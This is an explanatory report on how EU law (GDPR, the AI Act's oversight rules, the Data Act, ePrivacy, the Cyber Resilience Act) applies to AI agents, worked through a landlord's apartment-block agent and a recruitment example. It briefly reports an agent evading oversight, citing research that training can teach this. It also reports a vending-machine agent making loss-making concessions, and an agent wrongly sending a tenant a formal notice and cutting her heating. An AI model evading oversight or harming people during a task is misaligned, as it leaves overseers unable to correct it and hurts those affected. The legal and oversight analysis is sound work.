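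The owner of the apartment block should therefore decide what data each function can use and keep before the agent starts. The heating function doesn't need the rent ledger, and the arrears function doesn't need occupancy estimates, so neither should have access to the other's data. The door camera doesn't need to keep pictures of people who rang the wrong bell. These limits would have prevented the worst mistake in flat 14, where a wrong guess about the heating could have turned a reminder into a notice, and they work even when nobody is paying attention.

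Article 25 currently binds controllers, so the owner has the duty even though the software firm designed the product. A small landlord may be unable to change the firm's settings. The Council of the EU's June draft would extend the duty to processors, including the software firm when it runs the agent for the owner.

A controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35 lists some cases that always require one. One is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This case isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so an organisation can't avoid the assessment by adding a human reviewer. Another is large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

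Regulators have listed nine signs of high risk and usually expect an assessment if two of them are present. The apartment block has at least three, because the agent evaluates tenants' payment behaviour, combines meter readings with other records, and is a new technology whose effects nobody knows well.

The assessment has to describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures to address those risks. Where appropriate, the controller must ask the people affected for their views. Asking tenants would be useful here, because they are more likely than a software engineer to point out that a flat can look empty when someone is ill. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the owner has to consult the data protection authority before switching the agent on.

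However, the owner writes the assessment and, under the GDPR, doesn't have to publish it. An authority may not see it until something has gone wrong. A careless owner can describe the property manager as a safeguard without mentioning how many notices he has to read, and a tenant couldn't easily find out about the omission.

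## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

A landlord can take formal notices outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager review each one properly, but adding a reviewer doesn't remove any duties under the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidance treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its detailed oversight rules apply only to them.

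### How a system becomes high-risk

The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that some automated decision-making software doesn't meet this definition. A thermostat that follows a fixed rule is one example. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents meet the definition but are not necessarily high-risk.

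A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III of the Act. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents show the intended use.

Systems in Annex III are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only sort incoming documents. The provider must record why the exemption applies, and authorities can ask to see that record. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

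The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, but they will probably influence how national authorities classify systems.

### Faces, heating, benefits and jobs

The biometrics entry in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. A camera that compares every visitor's face with a list falls under this entry, but a fingerprint reader that only confirms a tenant's identity does not. The entry also covers uses outside security, such as software that finds public figures in media archives, an example from the European Commission's *Biometrics*.

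For critical infrastructure, the list covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

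Software that keeps the pressure in a district heating network within safe limits is therefore a safety component. An agent that turns down radiators to save money can also endanger a tenant who is ill, by leaving the flat cold. The high-risk rules would probably still not apply to the owner of the apartment block, because adjusting radiators in one building is hardly the same as running a heating supply. The amended Act also helps makers of wireless thermostats, because a product does not count as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference.

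Essential services include public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* covers systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have fit that description, but it might not have counted as AI because it used a fixed rule to spread annual income evenly across the year. Credit scoring is also on the Act's high-risk list, and the preamble mentions housing among the services that a credit score can affect. An agent that rates rental applicants' ability to pay is therefore probably high-risk.

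In employment, the list covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares nine categories of agent and finds that most share the same basic design. An agent's legal treatment depends on where it is used, what it does and whose rights it affects.

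| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is on the list |
| Camera that compares all visitors with a list | Yes | Remote biometric identification |
| Agent that rates rental applicants' ability to pay | Probably | It evaluates creditworthiness |
| Agent that lowers radiators to save energy | Probably not | One building is hardly critical infrastructure |
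| Agent that reads a rent ledger and sends formal notices | Probably not | No listed use seems to fit |
| Agent that books business trips | No | No listed use |

The formal notice is the most serious thing the agent in the apartment block does, and it probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

### When a general-purpose agent falls outside

An office agent that books trips, writes code and drafts emails is not high-risk as long as its provider doesn't intend it for a use the Act lists as high-risk. But if a manager gives the agent a single instruction to rank forty job applicants, the company changes the agent's purpose, and Article 25 then treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system. The manager may not realize that the instruction has this effect.

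The original provider normally has to give the new one documentation, information about known failures and technical access. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. A provider can put this restriction in its terms, and an employer who ignores it must then meet the technical requirements for software it didn't build and probably can't inspect.

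Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to be able to stop an agent outside the high-risk category. The GDPR still applies to these agents, as do the AI Act's transparency rules in some cases. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text including the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and these must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruitment agent that ranks applicants and sends rejections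 illustrates each of them.

Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The provider should tell the employer if the recruitment agent tends to underrate people with career gaps, and the overseer should be able to see a sudden rise in rejections.

Clause (b) requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may do little to counter it, since biased advice still shifted the decisions of recruiters and bankers after Gaudeul and colleagues warned them. A provider could therefore have reviewers record their own view before they see the ranking.

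Clause (c) also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. If an applicant scores 62, the recruiter needs to know whether that is a probability, a rank or the share of keywords in the applicant's CV that matched the advertisement.

Clause (d) gives overseers the power to ignore, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system in a particular case. For example, a recruiter can return an applicant to the shortlist, but this won't help the employer or the applicant if the agent has already sent a rejection and she has taken another job. This power is therefore more useful if the agent waits a day before sending its messages.

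Finally, clause (e) requires a way to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or similar control. If someone halts an agent halfway through sending 300 rejections, the records should show who has received one.

Under *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they can't override themselves. A preamble helps to interpret a law but doesn't create separate duties.

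Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. An authority could argue that people can't "effectively" oversee a system if they miss most of the errors planted to test them. A provider could reply that it supplied a clear manual, a readable screen and a working stop button.

### What deployers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but Article 26 doesn't mention time, workload or incentives. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. For example, an employer could train its reviewers well but pay them by the number of rankings they approve.

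Deployers must monitor the system while they use it. If they have reason to believe it poses a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

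Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people, some of whom have a right to an explanation.

### Logs and the second impact assessment

High-risk systems must record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. The software firm has a similar duty if it holds the logs on its own servers.

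Six months may be too short a time to keep logs, because it would not have preserved the evidence of the break-in that Anthropic discovered after about seven months. Deployers that keep logs for longer have to justify holding the extra personal data.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. High-risk systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private employer that uses an AI agent for recruitment doesn't need this assessment, but a landlord who uses one to score applicants' creditworthiness probably does.

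The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system and how often, who could be harmed and how, what the human overseers will do, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This is an advantage over the GDPR's impact assessment, which an authority may not see until after an incident. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the GDPR assessment and requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to produce a template questionnaire. A template saves work, but makes it easier for deployers to write that a manager reviews all cases without mentioning how many cases there are.

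### Police cameras and the two-person rule

Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with a few exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

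Even then, national law must allow the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. A deployment like London's Croydon pilot, which compared hundreds of thousands of passers-by with a police watch list, would be hard to fit into these exceptions.

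This ban doesn't cover shops or landlords. Their systems can still be high-risk, and the GDPR restricts their use of biometric data.

Police have more freedom when they search recorded footage. They need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. That exception probably covers the common case of identifying a face from a shop's camera. Police can't run untargeted searches, must document each use, and can't take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. This last rule addresses a misunderstanding that British inspectors found among some investigators, who didn't know that a match is only a lead.

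For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who those people were.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 9% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. The rule therefore prevents many wrong identifications but also misses some wanted people. Real checkers' errors won't be fully independent, because both look at the same blurred picture. A second checker who knows that the first has agreed is also more likely to agree, so it matters that they work separately.

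The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are areas where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom or their right to stay in a country. The exception doesn't cover landlords, so if the apartment block's camera recognised approaching visitors and opened the door for them, two people would have to confirm each match while the visitor waited.

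### The timetable in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which lawmakers are still debating.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including most real-time police use of face recognition |
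| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III uses, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

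The ban on real-time police use therefore applies now, but nobody has to comply yet with Article 14 or Article 26, including the two-person rule. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for AI in products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Many systems will remain exempt even after these dates. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the amended Act, a company that sells one unit before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer could buy a recruitment system in 2029 that isn't required to have Article 14 features and take on no duties under Article 26. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2030.

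This exemption may matter less for agents because their providers update them often. But it is unclear when adding a few tools or switching to a new language model counts as a "significant" change. An agent can also start behaving differently because of what it has stored in its memory, without anyone changing its design.

### The draft standard on oversight

Harmonised standards will help providers work out what Article 14 requires. Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

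In January 2026, the working draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. The European standards bodies have since split up these subjects, and by May, Part 1 of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. Human oversight is now in prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards institute, published in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public enquiry until 7 October. The standards bodies had hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

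The standard could settle practical questions that Article 14 leaves open, such as how to test a stop button or check whether reviewers catch errors. If it requires only documents and training, providers could gain the presumption of compliance without showing that their overseers are effective.

### Why agents fit the rules badly

Article 14 works best when a system produces one output and a person has time to read it before it takes effect. An agent may take dozens of steps in a minute. An overseer who understands the tenth step only after the fiftieth is too late to stop it, and clause (d) is of little use once the agent has paid a bill or sent a file to another company.

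Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, the Act relies on AI having clear boundaries when it reaches the market, fairly stable risks, and separate roles for providers and deployers. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. Each discount might have looked reasonable to someone watching the sales, and the problem became clear only from the pattern across them.

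The Act also divides duties awkwardly. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, but the deployer chooses the overseers and decides how many cases they get. Only one sentence of Article 26 covers the qualities and support those people need. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents also widen the information gap between the companies involved. In the apartment block, the software firm may not know how the AI company has changed the underlying model, and the owner will know even less.

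Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They want providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The inventory would help bystanders, since a provider listing everyone a door camera affects would have to include someone delivering a parcel. They also warn that training can teach agents to evade oversight.

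By early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Omnibus now mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

These criticisms would be stronger if Article 14 said that someone must watch the agent live. It lets providers build in oversight measures, such as a delay before each message or a block on payments, and requires measures that suit the system's autonomy. An agent that acts too fast to supervise could therefore need stricter limits, or fail to meet Article 14 at all. It is uncertain whether authorities will read the article this way.

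### A duty to oversee or a test of human presence

Despite these weaknesses, Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it still applies when a person takes a meaningful part in a decision. Overseers must still be able to understand, correct and stop the system. Baum and Laux stress that overseers need the ability to intervene effectively, as well as a position from which to do it.

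They also point out that an overseer can change the software, the reviewer's screen or the organisation of the work, and can correct the reviewer, as well as intervening in individual decisions. For example, if a recruiter approves every ranking within five seconds, the overseer can notice this and reduce the caseload. Article 22 of the GDPR does not provide for an overseer separate from the reviewer.

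One employee may hold both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a problem designers must solve. A recruiter who approves the rankings would have trouble noticing if she were approving all of them. She may also rely too heavily on the agent's summaries to provide an independent check.

The stronger duty protects only people affected by high-risk systems. If a manager properly reviews the formal notice to the tenant of flat 14 before it goes out, probably neither article protects the tenant.

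## Rules on connected devices and the data they produce

The agent that turns down radiators in the apartment block is probably not a high-risk AI system, so the AI Act's oversight rules won't apply to it. But three other EU laws cover the meters and valves it relies on. The Data Act gives users of connected devices a right to the data those devices produce. The ePrivacy Directive restricts who may read or store information on someone's device. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make devices secure and to fix security flaws.

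Suppose the tenant of flat 14 signs up with an energy company whose agent finds the cheapest hours to run her washing machine and water heater. The agent needs the readings from her smart meter. The landlord bought the meter, and its manufacturer keeps the readings on its own platform. EU electricity law has separate rules for official meters that belong to the network operator.

### Who can have the readings sent

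The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the Data Act, gives most of its rights to the "user" of a connected product. A user is a person or company that owns the product, has a temporary contractual right to use it, or receives a related digital service. One product can have several users. The landlord is a user because it owns the meter. The tenant is probably one too, since the preamble mentions renters, but the landlord could argue that she rents only the flat. A clause in the lease stating whether she also has the right to use the meter would settle this.

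If the meter is part of what a tenant rents, the landlord has to tell her, before she signs the lease, what data the meter can generate, whether it does so continuously, where it stores the data and how she can retrieve or erase them.

As a user, the tenant can ask the manufacturer to send the readings to the energy company, or the company can ask on her behalf. The manufacturer must act without undue delay and supply data of the same quality as its own, in real time where that is relevant and feasible. It can charge the energy company for this but not the tenant. According to the preamble, a user's request for access should be carried out automatically, without the manufacturer reviewing or approving it. The Act deliberately removes this human check because manufacturers could use it to obstruct customers. As a result, the tenant's click may be the only human decision before her data is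 shared for years.

The manufacturer can refuse to share data on a few grounds. It can withhold trade secrets if the recipient won't agree to protect them, and in exceptional cases refuse to disclose them at all. Contracts can also restrict sharing that would undermine a product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. The manufacturer must report such refusals to an authority, and the tenant can challenge them. Fifteen-minute totals from one flat are unlikely to reveal a trade secret. The Council of the EU's June draft of the Digital Omnibus would also allow refusal when there is a high risk that trade secrets will end up with companies subject to weak foreign laws, including EU companies under foreign control.

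She also can't use this right to send the readings to a "gatekeeper", a very large platform company that the European Commission has designated under another law. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are gatekeepers, so she can't use it to send the readings to Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. But the manufacturer can still voluntarily agree to share the readings with them, and a smaller energy company can run its agent on a gatekeeper's cloud servers, so the exclusion does more to limit these companies' market power than to keep household data off their machines.

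The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, with some parts following in September 2026 and September 2027, according to EURLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make their data easily accessible to users by default. Older products, such as meters, are exempt from this design requirement, but their manufacturers must still hand over the data they hold.

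### What the energy company gets and what it may do

The right covers raw readings and data that the manufacturer has cleaned up enough to be usable. It doesn't cover conclusions that a company has drawn from them with its own complex software. The tenant can therefore get the totals from her meter, but probably not the label "unoccupied" that a program attached to her flat. She would have to request that label, which harmed her when she had flu, under the GDPR as her personal data. She also can't get the finer measurements that the meter discards, because the Act doesn't oblige anyone to store them.

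The energy company may use the customer's readings only for purposes it has agreed with her, needs her agreement to pass them on, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. It should not profile people, even for automated decisions, unless the service she requested strictly requires it. This limit is hard to apply to an energy-saving agent. To find a cheap hour for the washing machine, the agent needs some data on when she uses electricity, but it hardly needs a stored record of the nights she was away.

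The preamble adds that ending the company's access should be as easy as granting it. This gives the tenant continuing control, but only over the data. If the agent also controls her water heater, cutting off the readings won't necessarily stop its commands. A badly designed agent might even treat the missing data as zero consumption and infer that she is away.

The Data Act's specific limits on manufacturers apply to non-personal data, which they may use only under a contract with the user. Readings from a single tenant's flat are personal data, so the tenant depends mainly on the GDPR to limit how the manufacturer uses them.

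### When the readings describe someone else

The landlord is a user of the meter in flat 14, but that doesn't entitle it to see the readings, because they describe the tenant. The manufacturer may release them to the landlord only if the landlord has a legal basis under the GDPR, such as the tenant's consent or a contract with her that makes the data necessary. The landlord must also tell her what it wants the data for. Alternatively, the manufacturer can supply anonymous data, such as a total for all sixty flats. The total is enough to compare the building's electricity use from month to month, and it doesn't show when anyone is at home.

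If the tenant isn't a user, she can still use the GDPR's right to data portability, which is weaker. It applies only if the manufacturer processes her data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract, and the manufacturer has to send the data directly to the energy company only if that is technically feasible. The Data Act's preamble notes that the GDPR doesn't specify whether portability covers data that a device observes, which is the only kind a meter collects.

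The law offers less to the people who live with her. Suppose her partner works nights. The preamble suggests that when several people's data are mixed, a data holder can send only the user's own. But the meter records one total for the flat, and nobody can separate his electricity use from hers, so the energy company will learn when he sleeps. The Data Act gives him no veto unless he is a user himself. The company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to handle his data, but he may not know that it has the data.

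A similar problem arises when a new tenant moves in. Accounts should let users delete their data when someone else takes over a device, but if the previous tenant forgot, the account may still hold a history of her habits.

### Reading information from a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law that each member state has put into its own legislation, is best known as the reason for cookie banners. It requires the consent of the subscriber or user before anyone stores information in that person's "terminal equipment" or reads information already there. Consent is not needed for simply transmitting a communication, or for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the person has explicitly requested. According to the preamble to the EU's Data Act, connected devices count as terminal equipment if they connect to a public communications network, even indirectly,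 as a smart meter does when it connects through a hub.

The rule applies first to the manufacturer, because the manufacturer reads the meter. It can probably rely on the exception for a requested service when it collects the readings that metering requires, but it would need consent to read the meter to work out which appliances to advertise. If the energy company reads the meter directly instead of using the manufacturer's platform, it also needs consent or an exception. The exception for a requested service probably applies, because the tenant asked for the service.

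It is less clear whose consent counts. If the landlord pays for the hub's internet connection, the landlord is the subscriber and may argue that its own consent is enough, which the phrase "subscriber or user" doesn't rule out. The landlord would still need a legal basis under the GDPR for the tenant's data. A meter in a cupboard has no screen for requesting consent, so consent is likely to come once, through an app or a contract, when somebody installs the device.

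The rule, read literally, also covers commands, because a new target temperature is information that the agent stores in the radiator valve. But the landlord asked for the heating service, so the exception would probably apply and the tenant couldn't use the rule to keep her heating on.

The Digital Omnibus would change the directive. The Commission had proposed letting people state their choice once, for example in their browser, and requiring online services to respect it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the governments rejected this in October. They want to keep the ePrivacy rule but allow more purposes without consent, including measuring a service's audience and protecting the security of a user's device. The security exception matters most for connected devices, since a manufacturer could check a meter for flaws without asking the user. That is reasonable, because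 a hacked meter can harm other people too, but the user could no longer refuse. For now, the current rule applies.

### Secure devices and exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, such as meters, hubs, valves and electronic door locks. It does not cover an agent that runs only on its supplier's servers, unless a product depends on that agent for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the agent. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act can also apply when code written by a coding agent ends up in such a product.

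Manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. They must protect it against unauthorised access, limit the data it processes to what is necessary, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act lists smart meter gateways, which link meters to the outside world, as critical products, and smart locks, security cameras and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home as important products. Products on either list can face stricter checks before sale.

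The Act also requires that users be able to postpone automatic security updates or turn automatic updating off, and permanently erase all their data and settings. Products must record security-related activity, such as access to their data or changes to their functions, but users can opt out. In a rented flat, whoever manages the devices will often have these controls. The landlord could postpone a security update to the lock on the tenant's door, leaving the tenant to bear the risk.

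If attackers use a flaw in the meter to see which flats are empty, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. These reports go through a single platform to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which might mean the landlord and not the tenant. The GDPR separately requires the controller to warn the tenant if the leak puts her at high risk.

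Under the Act as adopted, these reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The technical details are still being worked out, and Nannini and colleagues count seventeen product standards in development at ETSI, a European standards body, for routers, connected consumer devices and other categories.

### A valve that works as designed

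None of these duties would have helped much when the agent turned down the heating in flat 14. The meter was accurate, nobody had hacked the valve, and the landlord had authorised the system. The table compares that mistake with three other events in the same flat.

| Event | Data Act | ePrivacy rule | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The energy company receives the readings | The tenant can start and end this | Her request probably replaces consent | The meter must protect the data |
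| The manufacturer reads the meter to choose advertisements | Adds little, because the data are personal | Requires consent | Requires the product to limit its data to what is necessary |
| An attacker closes the radiator valve | No specific protection | Forbids access without consent | The manufacturer must report and fix the flaw |
| The agent closes the valve by mistake | The tenant may be able to get the valve's records | Probably no protection | No duty to report or correct the mistake |

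The records in the last row could still help the tenant. If she counts as a user of the valve, she can ask for its settings and the times they changed, and use them to show that her radiator fell to 15 degrees while she was at home. But she can do this only afterwards, and the records won't contain the agent's reasons.

Lawmakers wrote these three laws to deal with manufacturers that lock up data, companies that snoop on devices, and insecure products. Requiring people to watch every connected thermostat would be absurd, but lawmakers could have required lighter protections, such as a temporary manual override, and none of the laws includes one. A manufacturer must give warning of an exploited flaw in a valve within 24 hours, but these laws set no deadline for it to tell anyone that an agent has been closing valves in occupied flats.

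### The rule on stopping automated contracts

The Data Act contains one rule about stopping an automated process. Article 36 covers smart contracts that execute data-sharing agreements. Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement automatically and keep a protected, chronological record of what they do, often on a blockchain. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements as robust access controls, archiving of transactions and code, a way to terminate or interrupt the contract safely, and consistency with the underlying agreement.

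If the manufacturer used a smart contract to release the tenant's readings each time the energy company paid, Article 36 would require a way to stop the contract. But it doesn't require anyone to supervise the contract, and stopping it would interrupt the data sharing, not the water heater. The article doesn't cover an agent that shares data without a smart contract.

Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update* explains that the Commission wants to remove Article 36's requirements completely. The Council of the EU also deletes them in its June draft, arguing that terms such as "robustness" have no clear definition, that harmonised standards don't exist, and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. The first two problems are good reasons to rewrite the rule. The third is a weaker reason to abolish it, because people most need a way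 to stop a contract when its designers would otherwise leave them without one. Article 36 remains in force until the Omnibus becomes law.

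## What affected people can demand and who must answer

The tenant of flat 14 needs mainly the GDPR to get the formal notice the agent sent her withdrawn, because getting a valve's records under the Data Act won't make anyone withdraw it. She has to find out that an agent was involved, get an explanation, give her side, have a person reconsider the case, and get the result changed.

### Finding out that a system was involved

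An organisation that makes automated decisions that Article 22 restricts must tell people so without being asked, and explain the logic and likely consequences. Anyone can also ask an organisation what data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more for complex requests, which is a long time for a tenant already under notice.

The AI Act adds a duty that applies regardless of a system's risk level. Since 2 August 2026, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). This helps a tenant who chats with the landlord's virtual assistant, but not one whose heating is turned off by an AI system they never deal with directly.

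CIANum points out that when several agents handle a person's information, she may not know which of them collected it, where it is now, who else received it or which controller to ask. Suppose a landlord's agent rejects a rental applicant after consulting a screening firm's agent, which had bought her address history from a third company. She has heard only of the landlord. Her request to the landlord should lead her to the screening firm, and a request there should lead to the third company. Even if everybody answers within a month, she may need three months to find the wrong address that caused the rejection.

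This works only if the landlord knows which services its agent used. CIANum wants agents to keep a trace of each task that shows the data, the agents, the outside services and the order of events. But it would show this trace to the user, here the landlord, so the applicant would still have to ask. Logs can also contain staff instructions to the agent. The AEPD says a duly justified access request could cover these instructions, which might reveal, for example, that an employee told the agent to prefer applicants without children.

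Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned of the agents' actions only from the AI companies, and an individual doesn't even have server logs to check.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom court papers call CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

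The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". According to a Vienna court, that information even suggested that she was creditworthy. CK won in October 2019, but the agency gave her nothing further. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

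The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person needs in order to contest a decision. It held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither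 is concise and intelligible. The controller must meet this duty even if the system is complicated.

For a credit profile, the Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Another part of the same article gives the person the right to see the data, which lets them check it for mistakes.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that national law may not set a general rule against access where a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did.

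The judgment helps the tenant of flat 14 challenge the notice. A good explanation would tell her that the agent sent a formal notice because she owed two months' rent and the building's records listed her flat as empty, and that she would have received a reminder if the records hadn't listed it as empty. She can dispute that record at once, because she was at home. But the ruling came more than five years after CK had won her first case, and it still left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to tell her.

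### Explaining what an agent did

A credit agency can change one item of data, run its formula again and see how this affects the score. This is harder with an agent, which may take different steps on the same data. The landlord could ask the agent why it sent the notice, but the language model would write a plausible reason that may not match the procedure it "actually applied".

Repeating the decision would be more reliable. Suppose the landlord runs the agent 20 times from the stored inputs and 20 times from the same inputs without the note that the flat is empty. If the agent chooses the formal notice 18 times with the note and twice without it, the landlord can tell the tenant that the note probably made the difference. For this test, the landlord needs the agent's memory as it was that day, the same version of the model and the replies from every outside service. If the software firm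 has since replaced the model, the landlord may be unable to reconstruct the decision.

When several companies contribute to a decision, each can explain only its own part. The screening firm knows how it rated the applicant, and the landlord can find out how much that rating mattered to the landlord's agent. The applicant needs both explanations and has to put them together herself.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

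The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies to decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a landlord can argue that the tenant has no such right if a manager took a meaningful part in the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even if a person made the final choice.

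The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

| Decision | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under the AI Act |
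|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a formal notice by itself | Yes | Probably not, since the system is not high-risk |
| A manager properly reviews the notice first | Probably not | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A recruiter reads an AI ranking and rejects an applicant | Only if the ranking in effect decided the matter | Yes |
| The agent turns down a radiator | Only if the effects are serious | Probably not |

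According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the new right in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. That is a fair point about fully automated decisions, but many employers use AI to rank people and then let a recruiter choose. It is doubtful whether the GDPR right applies in those cases, so Article 86 could help there.

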